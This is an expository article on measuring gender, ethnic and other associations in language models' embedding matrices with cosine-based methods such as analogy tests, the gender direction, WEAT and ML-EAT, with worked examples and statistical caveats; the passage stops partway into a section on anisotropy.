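# Static embedding-space probes of bias and ideological content in pretrained language models

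## What a static probe of an embedding matrix reads

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. For every word, or piece of a word, it stores a list of numbers (a vector) that training has adjusted over a very large body of text. Words that people use in similar ways tend to end up with similar vectors. In a static probe, a researcher picks some words, looks up their stored vectors and compares them, without running the model on any text. Researchers have used such probes to look for gender and ethnic stereotypes, for words whose vectors lie closer to "good" or to "bad", and for political leanings. The arithmetic is easy, and the main difficulty is knowing which vectors one has measured and what their nearness means.

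### From a word to a row and back

A program called a tokenizer splits a sentence such as "The hospital hired a nurse" into tokens, the units the model works with. A common word such as "nurse" is usually one token, which often includes the preceding space, so "nurse" with and without a leading space are different tokens. A rare word such as "phlebotomist" is usually split into several. Each token has a number that picks out one row of a large table, the embedding matrix, and that row is the vector that enters the model. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) writes the lookup as a multiplication: a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position given by the token's number, times the matrix, gives the row. The lookup doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so "nurse" has the same row here as in "He tends to nurse a grudge."

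The row then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector using information from earlier tokens, and the vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. "Nurse" meaning a hospital worker and "nurse" as in nursing a grudge start from the same row but soon have different hidden states.

At the end, the model uses the unembedding matrix (often `lm_head` in code) to get from a vector back to words. This matrix also holds one vector per token. The score of token *j* is the dot product *h · u_j*, where *h* is the last hidden state and *u_j* is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The model then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

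Since the two tables have the same shape, a model can use one table for both jobs, which is called having "tied weights". Qwen3.5-4B, from Alibaba's Qwen family, does this. Its model card lists a table with 248,320 rows of 2,560 numbers and describes the output as "Tied to token embedding". That table holds about 636 million of the model's 4 billion numbers, and a second table would add as many again. For the larger Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen lists the same number of rows with 4,096 numbers each but doesn't describe the output as tied, so this model presumably has two tables. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in the previous generation, Qwen3, where models up to 4B tie their weights and those from 8B upwards do not. Some larger models from other families are tied, however. The documentation of fairseq2, a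 software library from Meta's researchers, lists Google's Gemma 4 models as tied up to 31B.

Whether a model ties its input and output tables affects what a static probe measures. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied version of the open model OLMo-1B. In the untied version, the input and output vectors of the same token had an average cosine similarity (defined below) of 0.012, so they were unrelated as they stood. Fitting the best linear map from one table to the other raised the average only to 0.574. "The embedding of *nurse*" is therefore ambiguous in an untied model, and a study has to say which table it uses. After the same kind of fitting, the tied version's single table was more similar to the untied output table (0.719) than to the untied input table (0.525). The two versions were trained on somewhat different data, which may have affected the comparison, but GPT-Neo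 and Pythia, another tied and untied pair, gave the same ordering. A probe of a tied model thus mostly measures how the model predicts a word, and less how it represents the word as input.

### Cosine similarity, and why words used alike lie close together

The usual way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a · b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of *a*. In two dimensions, let *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3). Both have length 5, the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, so they point almost the same way. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as *a* and has a cosine of exactly 1 with it, because the formula ignores length. The vector (−4, 3) stands at a right angle to *a* and gives 0. The vector (−3, −4) points the opposite way and gives −1.

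In a space with thousands of dimensions, unlike in a plane, two directions picked at random are almost always close to a right angle. Guha computed the cosine for all pairs of tokens in dozens of open models and found that in many of them nearly all pairs lie close to 0. The exceptions are mostly variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats"; related words like "cat" and "dog" have noticeably lower cosines. In such a model a cosine of 0.3 is high. In other models, nearly all of which have tied embeddings, the average cosine is well above 0, typically between 0.1 and 0.9, so a cosine of 0.3 might not indicate any relation between two tokens.

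Training to predict the next token puts related words near one another, and the reason is easier to follow on the output side. Suppose the model has computed the hidden state *h* for some passage and given token *j* the probability *p_j*. If *j* comes next, the training step moves its output vector *u_j* towards *h* by an amount proportional to 1 − *p_j*. If it does not, the step moves *u_j* away from *h* in proportion to *p_j*. "Nurse" and "doctor" both fit the gap in "the ___ took her blood pressure" and many similar gaps, so over billions of steps their vectors move towards many of the same hidden states, and therefore towards each other.

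Corrections to the input vectors have to travel back through all the layers, and early in training they are weaker than corrections to the output vectors. In the untied OLMo run, Lopardo and colleagues found that after 20,000 steps the input vectors still had a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with their starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output vectors. Part of what a probe measures in an untied input table may therefore be left over from the random initialization.

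*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) tests the principle on an artificial language, where the right answer is known. The language has 48 token types, and a fixed rule makes each next token depend on the previous three. A small tied model was trained only on samples, with no information about which tokens belonged together. The distances between its learned vectors closely followed how differently the tokens behaved in context. For older word-vector methods, a formula describes what the vectors learn. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains that these methods learn the main patterns in a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to next-token training, where the table pairs contexts with words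 instead of words with words.

Word embeddings reflect how words are used, which is not quite the same as what they mean. The embeddings of "hot" and "cold" can lie close together, even though the words are opposites, because they fit into many of the same sentences.

### Three things that go by the name "embedding"

Much of the literature on bias in vectors is about a different object from the one described so far, which is easy to miss because both have the same name. Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024) distinguish three such objects in *Aligned at the Start*.

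Embeddings come in three kinds. The oldest are standalone word vectors, of which the best known are word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014). Each word has one vector regardless of context. Khatir and colleagues call these "static embeddings", and they use "base embeddings" for the rows of a language model's own embedding matrix. Base embeddings also have one vector per token, but they are learned as part of the model and used as its input. The third kind, hidden states or "contextual embeddings", exists only while the model processes a text. The terms are confusing because a static probe of a language model reads its base embeddings, while a probe of hidden states is called a contextual probe.

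Findings about word2vec do not necessarily hold for the rows of a language model's embedding matrix, although both are tables with one vector per entry, shaped by similar statistics. Anything word2vec learns about a word has to be stored in that word's vector to be usable later, whereas a language model has dozens of layers in which to compute what a word means. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) tests an extreme case with models whose input vectors come from images of the written characters and stay frozen throughout training. These models still learned language, so a model may have a stereotype that is missing from its rows.

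The rows also encode much that is unrelated to meaning. The blog post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* shows that a simple linear fit can recover a token's character count from its row, and that beginning with a space is another strong feature. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) finds clusters of typographic variants in both tied and untied models. Relations of meaning are also present, but fainter. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* averaged the difference between the vectors of countries and their capitals, and this one direction explained 18.58% of the variance for countries left out of the average, compared with 0.25% for a random direction. The post guesses, without measuring it, that the figure for real word2vec would be closer to 100%. A test by Guha also suggests that these relations are weaker in language models. In word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" famously lands near "queen". When Guha tried this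 on a language model's embedding matrix, "queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens but not the nearest.

*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) offers one of the better comparisons of how far results carry over between models, because it measures a single association in 12 of them, from static word vectors to frontier generative models. It tests whether people rate terms with more masculine associations as less concrete. Across words and phrases together, this pattern appeared in all 12 models, but the correlation ranged from −0.066 to −0.233. For single words alone, one model showed a small effect in the opposite direction. An earlier finding about word2vec is a reasonable prediction about a language model's embedding table, but it still needs to be checked there, especially if the size of the effect matters.

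### Four senses of "bias"

Suppose a probe returns a cosine of 0.35 between "nurse" and "woman" and 0.25 between "nurse" and "man" (invented but plausible figures). Many papers would report this as gender bias, but "bias" could mean at least four things here.

A finding that "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man" could mean that "nurse" appears in contexts more like those of "woman" in the training text. This statistical interpretation is the closest to what the cosine measures, and it carries no judgement. The association need not even concern the profession, because the single row for "nurse" also covers the verb, and sentences about nursing a baby would bring it closer to "woman" even if the text never mentioned the profession.

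An association in the embedding matrix could reflect a true regularity of the world. Most nurses are women, so it would be odd if vectors that reflect how people write about nurses showed no trace of this. The matrix also encodes regularities that are biases only in a sense that no one worries about. For example, Khatir and colleagues found that the tokens for the years 1816 to 2021 form a separate cluster and are largely in chronological order within it.

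The association could reflect a stereotype. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, define stereotyping as "negative, generally immutable abstractions about a labeled social group". The belief that nursing is women's work, or that a woman in a white coat cannot be the surgeon, goes well beyond the fact of who holds which job. But people express the belief and report the fact in much the same words, and both shift the word vectors in the same direction.

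Bias can also mean a harm done to people. Gallegos and colleagues distinguish representational harms, such as demeaning or erasing a group, from allocational ones, such as a hiring tool that passes over qualified applicants. They count stereotyping as a representational harm. It seems better to keep stereotypes and harms separate when discussing an embedding matrix, because a stereotype in a matrix that nobody uses has not yet hurt anyone. One has to test the model's behaviour to find out whether the closeness of two vectors leads to worse treatment of men who apply for nursing jobs.

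The figures 0.35 and 0.25 are compatible with each of these readings and with any combination of them. Outside information is of limited help in choosing among them. Labour statistics give the percentage of nurses who are women, but no formula converts that percentage into the cosine a fair model should have. Researchers can check whether the cosines of fifty occupations rise with the share of women in each, but a positive result would not separate labour-market facts from stereotypes, because most stereotypes about jobs follow the labour market too. Gallegos and colleagues criticize research on bias for often failing to state who is harmed and why the behaviour is harmful. This omission is especially easy to make with static probes, because the method produces a precise number without requiring researchers to address either question.

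### Why measure the table at all

There are still good reasons to probe the stored vectors. A chat model's answers can shift with the phrasing of the question, whereas a static probe needs no prompts, although the tester has some of the same freedom in choosing which words to compare. The model also cannot refuse a static probe. An assistant trained to decline questions about ethnic groups tells a tester very little, but anyone who computes the cosines from its embedding matrix gets the same values.

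Another attraction of probing the embedding matrix is that the model uses these vectors in its computation. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, stress that the rows are weights, so the relations among them do not depend on a particular input and "influence all inferences". To test this, they shifted a word's row in Gemma 3 models along a direction such as ugly to beautiful, then asked the model whether it associated the word more with, say, "kind" or "cruel". Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to choose "kind". Across many words and directions, these side effects were larger when the two directions were more closely aligned, and averaged about 10 percentage points for the closest pairs in the smallest model.

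That is decent evidence that position in the table can affect what a model does, but not that every pattern in the table has an effect. A reader of *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* removed the direction for token length from the small model Pythia-70m, expecting to disrupt its ability to break lines at an even width, but almost nothing changed. The post's author replied that in another model the same direction had mattered a lot for ending lines. Every input passes through the embedding matrix, but later layers may leave much of its information unused.

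A static probe requires access to a model's weights. Gallegos and colleagues sort measures of bias by whether they use a model's vectors, its probabilities or its generated text, and someone with only a chat window can use only the text. Outside researchers can therefore run static probes only on open-weight models, though staff at companies with closed models can probe their own. This rules out most of the strongest models for outsiders. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the closed model Claude Fable 5 first and the best open-weight model fifteenth on the Arena leaderboard of 19 June 2026, which ranks models by blind human comparisons.

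## Measuring association between words with cosine similarity

A single cosine means little on its own, so the standard measures all compare cosines from the same embedding table. Researchers developed most of these measures between 2013 and 2017 on word2vec and GloVe. The original results therefore describe standalone word vectors, but the formulas work just as well on the rows of a language model's embedding matrix.

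### Nearest neighbours

The simplest method computes cos(*w*, *v*) between a word *w* and every other word *v* in the vocabulary, then lists the *k* words with the highest values. The analyst chooses *k*, the vocabulary to search, and which results to filter out as uninteresting, such as plurals and capitalized variants.

If "nurse" is among the ten nearest neighbours of "woman", at most nine words in the vocabulary have a higher cosine with "woman", but "nurse" might be just as close to "man". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "nurse" is somewhat close to both words because all three refer to humans, and that only a difference between the two distances suggests bias.

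Even a difference in cosine similarity is weak evidence when it comes from one pair of words, since words such as "man" and "nurse" are also verbs. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) write in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* that if "programmer" is closer to "man" than to "woman", this "suggests (but is far from conclusive of)" a gender stereotype. To address this, they represent each concept by several words and average over them, as does most later work.

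### Analogy tests

An analogy test is a nearest-neighbour search around a computed point. To complete "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to ...", the usual method returns the word *d* with the highest value of

cos(*d*, *c*) − cos(*d*, *a*) + cos(*d*, *b*)

so the answer should resemble *c* and *b* but not *a*. Bolukbasi and colleagues took their title from a result of this method. Given "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ...", word2vec vectors trained on Google News returned "homemaker". That looks like a finding that the female counterpart of a programmer, in these vectors, is a homemaker.

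Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, showed that the answer "homemaker" to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." is partly a product of the software. The standard code excludes the three input words from the search, so it cannot answer "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." with "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. Without this restriction, the answers to the two questions became "computer programmer" and "doctor". Accuracy on the standard test set of factual analogies also dropped from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the method returned the second input word ("man is to king as woman is to king"). The vector arithmetic often moves the point so little that the nearest word is still one of the input words.

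Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a more systematic formula that needs only a seed pair such as "she" and "he". It scores every pair of words *x* and *y* by cos(*she* − *he*, *x* − *y*) if the two words are within a set distance of each other. Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. Of these, 29 were rated as stereotyped by at least five workers, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and 72 were rated as appropriate by at least five, including queen–king.

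With this formula, the analyst no longer chooses the question but still sets the maximum distance and the size of the vocabulary. Nissim and colleagues varied both settings for "man is to doctor as woman is to ...". The original settings gave "midwife". Halving the vocabulary changed the answer to "nurse", doubling it gave "gynecologist", and slightly reducing the maximum distance gave "doctors". "Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent word, so the original search, which covered only the first 50,000, could not have returned it.

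Analysts also choose which answers to publish. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial analogies in which the researchers accidentally entered their query the wrong way round. The researchers still found a biased-looking answer further down the list, and reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" when the search had produced the reverse. The paper's third version had new examples, but when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce them, one of the published answers ranked 7,172nd on average.

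Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies as evidence that word vectors encode human biases, though they don't dispute that the vectors do. Even without restrictions on which words can be returned, the formula of Bolukbasi and colleagues still gives the famous answer "nurse" to "he is to doctor as she is to ...". But the formula compares differences between words, and the difference between "doctor" and itself is zero, so "doctor" scores 0 and can hardly ever be the answer. Methods that measure chosen words directly, with no list of forbidden answers, provide better evidence.

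### The gender direction

The vectors for "she" and "he" differ mainly in gender, and so do those for "daughter" and "son". If gender has a consistent place in the vector space, these differences should point roughly the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed the difference for ten such pairs and then the first principal component of the ten, which is the single direction that accounts for as much of their variation as possible. It accounted for most of it, and far more than any other direction. If *g* is this gender direction, scaled to length 1, then a word's position on it is cos(*w*, *g*). To summarize a whole set *N* of words that ought to be neutral, they averaged the positions without regard to sign:

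DirectBias = mean over *N* of |cos(*w*, *g*)|^*c*

The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. At *c* = 1, each word counts in proportion to its distance from neutral, and at *c* = 0, any word that deviates from neutral counts fully, however slight the deviation.

The analyst also chooses the neutral words and the defining pairs, and the pairs are not interchangeable. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, then measured how accurately each pair sorted those words by gender. She–he sorted 92% correctly, and Mary–John sorted 75%.

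For 327 occupation words, with *c* = 1, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component, which seems too strong a conclusion. Two random directions in 300 dimensions, the size of these vectors, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046, so the average for occupations was less than twice what chance would produce. Word vectors are not random directions, so a comparison with ordinary nouns would have been more informative.

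The order of the occupations is stronger evidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the occupation words onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the "he" end. Ten US crowd workers per word rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections. GloVe vectors, trained with a different algorithm on different text, put the occupations in a similar order (rank correlation 0.81).

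Zero on the gender direction is not a reliable neutral point, however. The word "male" fell on the female side, though less far than "female". Bolukbasi and colleagues guess that phrases like "male nurse" are responsible. People tend to mention what is unexpected, and "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse". A positive value is therefore better evidence for a comparison, such as "nurse" being further towards the female end than "surgeon", than for a claim about one word.

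A value near zero doesn't show that a word is free of bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, relay an objection from earlier work that "math" and "delicate" might be equally similar to "he" and "she", while "math" lies near "scientific" and "delicate" lies near "caring". The stereotype would then be in which words are near each other, and a projection onto a single line would miss it.

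### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), does not use a direction in the embedding space. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words as fast as they can. Most people are faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a measure of association. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of speed.

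WEAT needs four lists of words. Two are target sets of equal size, *X* and *Y*, such as flowers and insects. The other two are attribute sets, *A* and *B*, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word *w* gets an association score:

*s*(*w*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

The effect size compares the two target sets:

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over *X* and *Y* together)

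A permutation test then estimates how likely such a difference would be by chance. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and subtracts the second set's total score from the first's for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose difference is at least as large as the observed one.

A positive result means that the words in *X* are, on average, closer to *A* than to *B* by a wider margin than the words in *Y* are. The analyst's main decision is choosing the four word lists. Using cosine rather than straight-line distance seems to matter little. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) got nearly identical effects with both in *Are We Consistently Biased?*.

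### One test worked by hand

In an example with invented scores, *X* contains "engineer" and "pilot", *Y* contains "nurse" and "dancer", *A* contains words for men and *B* contains words for women. The association scores are 0.10 for "engineer", 0.06 for "pilot", −0.04 for "nurse" and −0.08 for "dancer".

The mean of *X* is 0.08 and the mean of *Y* is −0.06, so they differ by 0.14. The mean of all four scores is 0.01, and their sample standard deviation is 0.084. The effect size is 0.14 / 0.084, or about 1.67. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) repeats the usual convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, so 1.67 looks very large.

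Four words allow only six splits into a first and second pair:

| First pair | Second pair | Difference in sums |
|---|---|---|
| engineer, pilot | nurse, dancer | 0.28 |
| engineer, nurse | pilot, dancer | 0.08 |
| engineer, dancer | pilot, nurse | 0.00 |
| pilot, nurse | engineer, dancer | 0.00 |
| pilot, dancer | engineer, nurse | −0.08 |
| nurse, dancer | engineer, pilot | −0.28 |

Only the real split reaches 0.28, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the lowest p-value possible with four words, because the real split is always counted. (The formula that Caliskan and colleagues print counts only strictly larger differences, which would give 0 here, but their prose has "observed (or greater)".) Three words per set allow 20 splits, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05. Four per set allow 70, and eight per set allow 12,870. An effect size of 1.67 can therefore come from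 far too few words to rule out chance. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also warns that a large effect size does not guarantee significance.

If every score were divided by ten, "engineer" would have 0.010 and "dancer" −0.008. The difference in means would fall from 0.14 to 0.014, but the standard deviation would also shrink tenfold, to 0.0084, so the effect size would still be 1.67 and the p-value still 1/6. Cosine differences too small to matter in practice can therefore produce the same effect size as substantial ones. Readers can't distinguish the two cases if a paper reports only *d* and *p* and omits the difference in means.

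The convention for small, medium and large effects also fits WEAT poorly. It comes from Cohen's *d*, which divides by the spread within the groups. WEAT divides by the spread of all the target words together, which grows with the gap between the groups. The effect size can therefore never exceed 2, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention in a footnote. (With the sample standard deviation and four words, the maximum is about 1.73, so 1.67 is close to it.) A WEAT effect size of 1.8 corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of more than 4.

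The convention is also misleading at the lower end, but for a different reason. Randomly splitting sixteen words with unrelated scores into two sets of eight gives an effect size above 0.5 or below −0.5 about a third of the time. With lists of that length, which are common, a "medium" effect alone is not evidence of an association.

### What the test found in GloVe and word2vec

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published psychological studies, most of them IATs, so they could not pick words that would give the answer they expected. They ran ten tests on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and repeated them on word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Two of the tests used names from a field experiment in which employers received nearly 5,000 identical résumés. In that experiment, applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered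 an interview than those with African American names.

| Target sets | Attribute sets | People (IAT) | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same, names from the résumé study | Pleasant, unpleasant | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
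| The same, names from the résumé study | Shorter pleasant, unpleasant lists | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

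All ten GloVe results were statistically significant, and so were all the word2vec results except the last. The signs of the effects match the human results impressively well, but their sizes are not comparable across columns, as Caliskan and colleagues stress. Because WEAT's "subjects" are words, whereas the IAT's are people, WEAT's p-value concerns whether other words would behave the same way, not variation among speakers.

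The flowers and instruments tests check the method, since few people would dispute those associations, and both sets of vectors showed them. The names tests are less stable. The effect size in the first fell from 1.41 to 0.58 in the Google News vectors, although the lists were nearly the same. Google News is a much smaller body of text, and Caliskan and colleagues suspect that the rarer names have noisier vectors there.

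Different text cannot be the whole explanation, because the algorithm that turns text into vectors can also affect the result. Lauscher and Glavaš trained several kinds of vectors on the same text, English Wikipedia. For European American and African American names, GloVe gave a significant effect of 1.16, while CBOW (one of the two word2vec methods) gave −0.28 and fastText gave −0.09, neither of them significant. The career and family test hardly changed, with values from 1.75 to 1.83.

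The effect also varied by language. In fastText vectors trained on the Wikipedias of seven languages, the mathematics and arts test gave 1.30 for English, an insignificant 0.46 for German and −0.88 for Turkish. GloVe vectors trained on tweets generally showed smaller effects than those trained on Wikipedia. This surprised Lauscher and Glavaš, who had no explanation for it.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak raise a more basic statistical objection. WEAT averages twice, first over the attribute words and then over the targets, and the first step discards the spread of the individual cosines. Eight very different cosines can therefore produce the same association score as eight similar ones. They modelled the individual cosines instead, and added control lists of neutral words and of ordinary human attributes, which the earlier studies had lacked. With the short word lists in common use, the uncertainty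 intervals were wide, and the data usually did not strongly support a claim of systematic bias.

Despite this objection, the permutation test is still a valid way to test whether these two target sets differ relative to these particular attribute words. But researchers usually want to conclude something about pleasantness or careers in general, and because the test treats the attribute lists as fixed, it can't show whether eight other career words would have given the same result. Others doubt the effect size itself. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) cautions that an effect may be an artifact of how the vectors are distributed in the space.

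### The single-word form

WEAT always needs two target sets. To score one word alone, Caliskan and colleagues divided its association score by the standard deviation of its own cosines with all the attribute words:

*s*(*w*) / (standard deviation of cos(*w*, *x*) over *A* and *B* together)

They called the method WEFAT, and later work calls it the single-category WEAT, or SC-WEAT. Suppose "nurse" has cosines of 0.35 and 0.31 with "woman" and "she", and 0.25 and 0.23 with "man" and "he". The means are 0.33 and 0.24, so the difference is 0.09. Dividing this by the sample standard deviation of the four cosines, 0.055, gives about 1.63. To get a p-value, the analyst reshuffles the attribute words between *A* and *B*, since there are no targets to reshuffle. *POLAR* (2026), which adapts WEAT to vectors that represent individual users, similarly relabels the words at random 2,000 times and counts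 large differences in either direction.

A positive result means that the word is closer to *A* than to *B*, by a margin that is large relative to how much its cosines vary across the two lists. Caliskan and colleagues used the scores to test whether word vectors carry facts. For 50 occupations, the strength of association with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in the occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. For 50 names shared by men and women, it correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with the name who are women.

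The correlation of 0.90 is much higher than the 0.51 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found with crowd ratings of stereotypes. This difference does not show that the vectors follow the labour market more closely than they follow stereotypes, because the two studies used different lists of occupations and different vectors. Caliskan and colleagues had also simplified their occupations to single words, turning "chemical engineer" into "engineer".

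SC-WEAT can also measure how pleasant a word's associations are. Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020) used it to score words for pleasantness, in a method called ValNorm, and their scores had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. They chose words that do not refer to social groups, such as words for flowers or weapons, because people broadly agree on how pleasant these are. The correlation is therefore evidence that SC-WEAT measures pleasantness well, rather than evidence of prejudice.

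### Splitting the single number: ML-EAT

In the last row of the table, young people's names had an effect size of 1.21 against old people's names in GloVe. Both sets of names are closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, and the effect size reflects only that this difference is larger for the young names. The test of instruments and weapons has a similar effect size, 1.53, but in that test instruments are closer to the pleasant words and weapons to the unpleasant ones.

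The hand-worked example shows why WEAT cannot distinguish these cases. Adding 0.10 to all four association scores gives "engineer" 0.20, "pilot" 0.16, "nurse" 0.06 and "dancer" 0.02. The means still differ by 0.14 and the standard deviation is still 0.084, so the effect size and p-value stay the same, even though "nurse" and "dancer" now lean towards the words for men.

The Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT), introduced in 2024, reports the ordinary WEAT effect size as its first level and breaks it into components at two further levels. The second level gives a separate effect size for each target set, which shows, for example, whether flower words are more similar to pleasant or unpleasant words, regardless of the insect words. The third gives one similarity for each pairing of a target set with an attribute set, four in total.

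At the second level, each target set can lean towards *A*, towards *B*, or towards neither. Two target sets with three possibilities each make nine patterns:

| | *Y* leans to *A* | *Y* leans to neither | *Y* leans to *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***X* leans to *A*** | Both favour *A* (young and old names) | Only *X* has a lean | Opposite leans (instruments and weapons) |
| ***X* leans to neither** | Only *Y* has a lean | No lean in either | Only *Y* has a lean |
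| ***X* leans to *B*** | Opposite leans, reversed | Only *X* has a lean | Both favour *B* |

Suppose a WEAT finds that one ethnic group's names are less pleasant than another's. The first group's names may lean towards unpleasant words, both groups' names may lean towards pleasant words to different degrees, or only the second group's names may lean, towards pleasant words. The first pattern would be evidence of hostility in the text, while the last might reflect favouritism towards the second group. WEAT gives all three patterns the same sign and possibly the same size, so the score alone may not distinguish them.

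The third level also shows whether the differences are large in absolute terms, information that was lost when every score in the hand-worked example shrank tenfold. But the component scores have a weakness that WEAT avoids. If the pleasant words are closer than the unpleasant words to nearly every word in the vocabulary, both target sets will seem to lean towards pleasantness. WEAT subtracts one target set's scores from the other's, so a shift that both share cancels out.

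### Projection on a semantic axis

The gender direction is one case of a more general construction. For any contrast with a vocabulary of opposites, such as kind and cruel or gentle and harsh, the analyst can average the differences between the pairs:

axis = mean of (*p* − *q*) over all pairs

where *p* is the word at the positive pole and *q* its opposite. A word's position on this semantic axis is cos(*w*, axis). The analyst chooses the pairs, whether to scale the vectors to length 1 first, and whether to average the differences or take their first principal component, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for gender. A positive position asserts that moving from the negative pole to the positive one takes you partly in the direction of the word.

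This sounds different from an association score but is nearly the same measurement. Suppose all word vectors have length 1, so that cosines are dot products. The mean cosine of *w* with the words in *A* is then the dot product of *w* with the average vector of *A*, written *m_A*, and likewise for *B*. Therefore

*s*(*w*) = *w* · (*m_A* − *m_B*) = |*m_A* − *m_B*| × cos(*w*, *m_A* − *m_B*)

The vector *m_A* − *m_B* is the semantic axis formed by pairing the words in *A* with those in *B*, in any order. Its length is the same for every *w*, so association scores and axis positions rank all words identically and give the same WEAT effect size. If a study reports both a WEAT and a projection based on the same words, the two results count as a single piece of evidence.

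The shorter the axis, the larger a word's cosine with it is relative to the word's association score. In two dimensions, let "kind" be (0.8, 0.6), "cruel" (0.6, 0.8) and the word of interest (1, 0). The word's cosines with the poles are 0.8 and 0.6, so its association score is 0.2. The axis is (0.2, −0.2), with length about 0.28, and the word's cosine with it is about 0.71. Opposites often have similar vectors, as "hot" and "cold" do, which makes the axis short and turns a modest difference in cosines into a high cosine with the axis. Accidental differences between the two words also make up a larger part of a short axis, which is a good reason to average over several pairs.

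An axis can also pick up a contrast that nobody intended. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations on the difference between "softball" and "football", two words without an explicit gender. The five occupations closest to the softball end were "pitcher", "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". They then removed the gender direction from the vectors and recomputed each word's similarity to "softball". The similarity barely changed for "pitcher", which is a softball position, but fell by 67% for "receptionist".

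Averaging over more pairs doesn't necessarily fix this. If writers use "kind", "gentle" and "caring" more often of women than of men, an axis built from those words and their opposites will partly reflect gender, however many pairs it has. Kozlowski and colleagues saw a similar overlap, between beauty and kindness, affect a model's answers in their experiment with "winter". An analyst who finds that "nurse" lies towards the kind end can check for gender's influence by computing the cosine between the kindness axis and the gender direction, and testing whether "nurse" keeps its position after removing the gender direction.

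## Mean token vectors and what they do to the measurements

Work on embedding matrices uses three different averages, and a paper may call any of them "the mean embedding". The vocabulary mean, or centroid, is the average of every row in the table. Subtracting it from a row shows how that token differs from the average token. The subword mean averages the tokens into which one word splits, which gives a word like "phlebotomist" a single vector when the table has no row for it. A concept mean averages several words that stand for an idea, such as "joy", "love" and "peace" for pleasantness. The vocabulary mean needs the most attention because it can distort a measurement even if the researcher never computes it.

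### Vectors that share a direction

In many models all the rows share a large component, so any two of them point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Suppose every row is the sum of a shared vector of length 2 and an individual vector of length 1, and that the individual vectors of unrelated tokens are at right angles to each other and to the shared vector. Each row then has length √5. The dot product of two unrelated rows is 4, all of it from the shared vector, so their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Centring subtracts the shared vector from every row, which reduces this cosine to 0.

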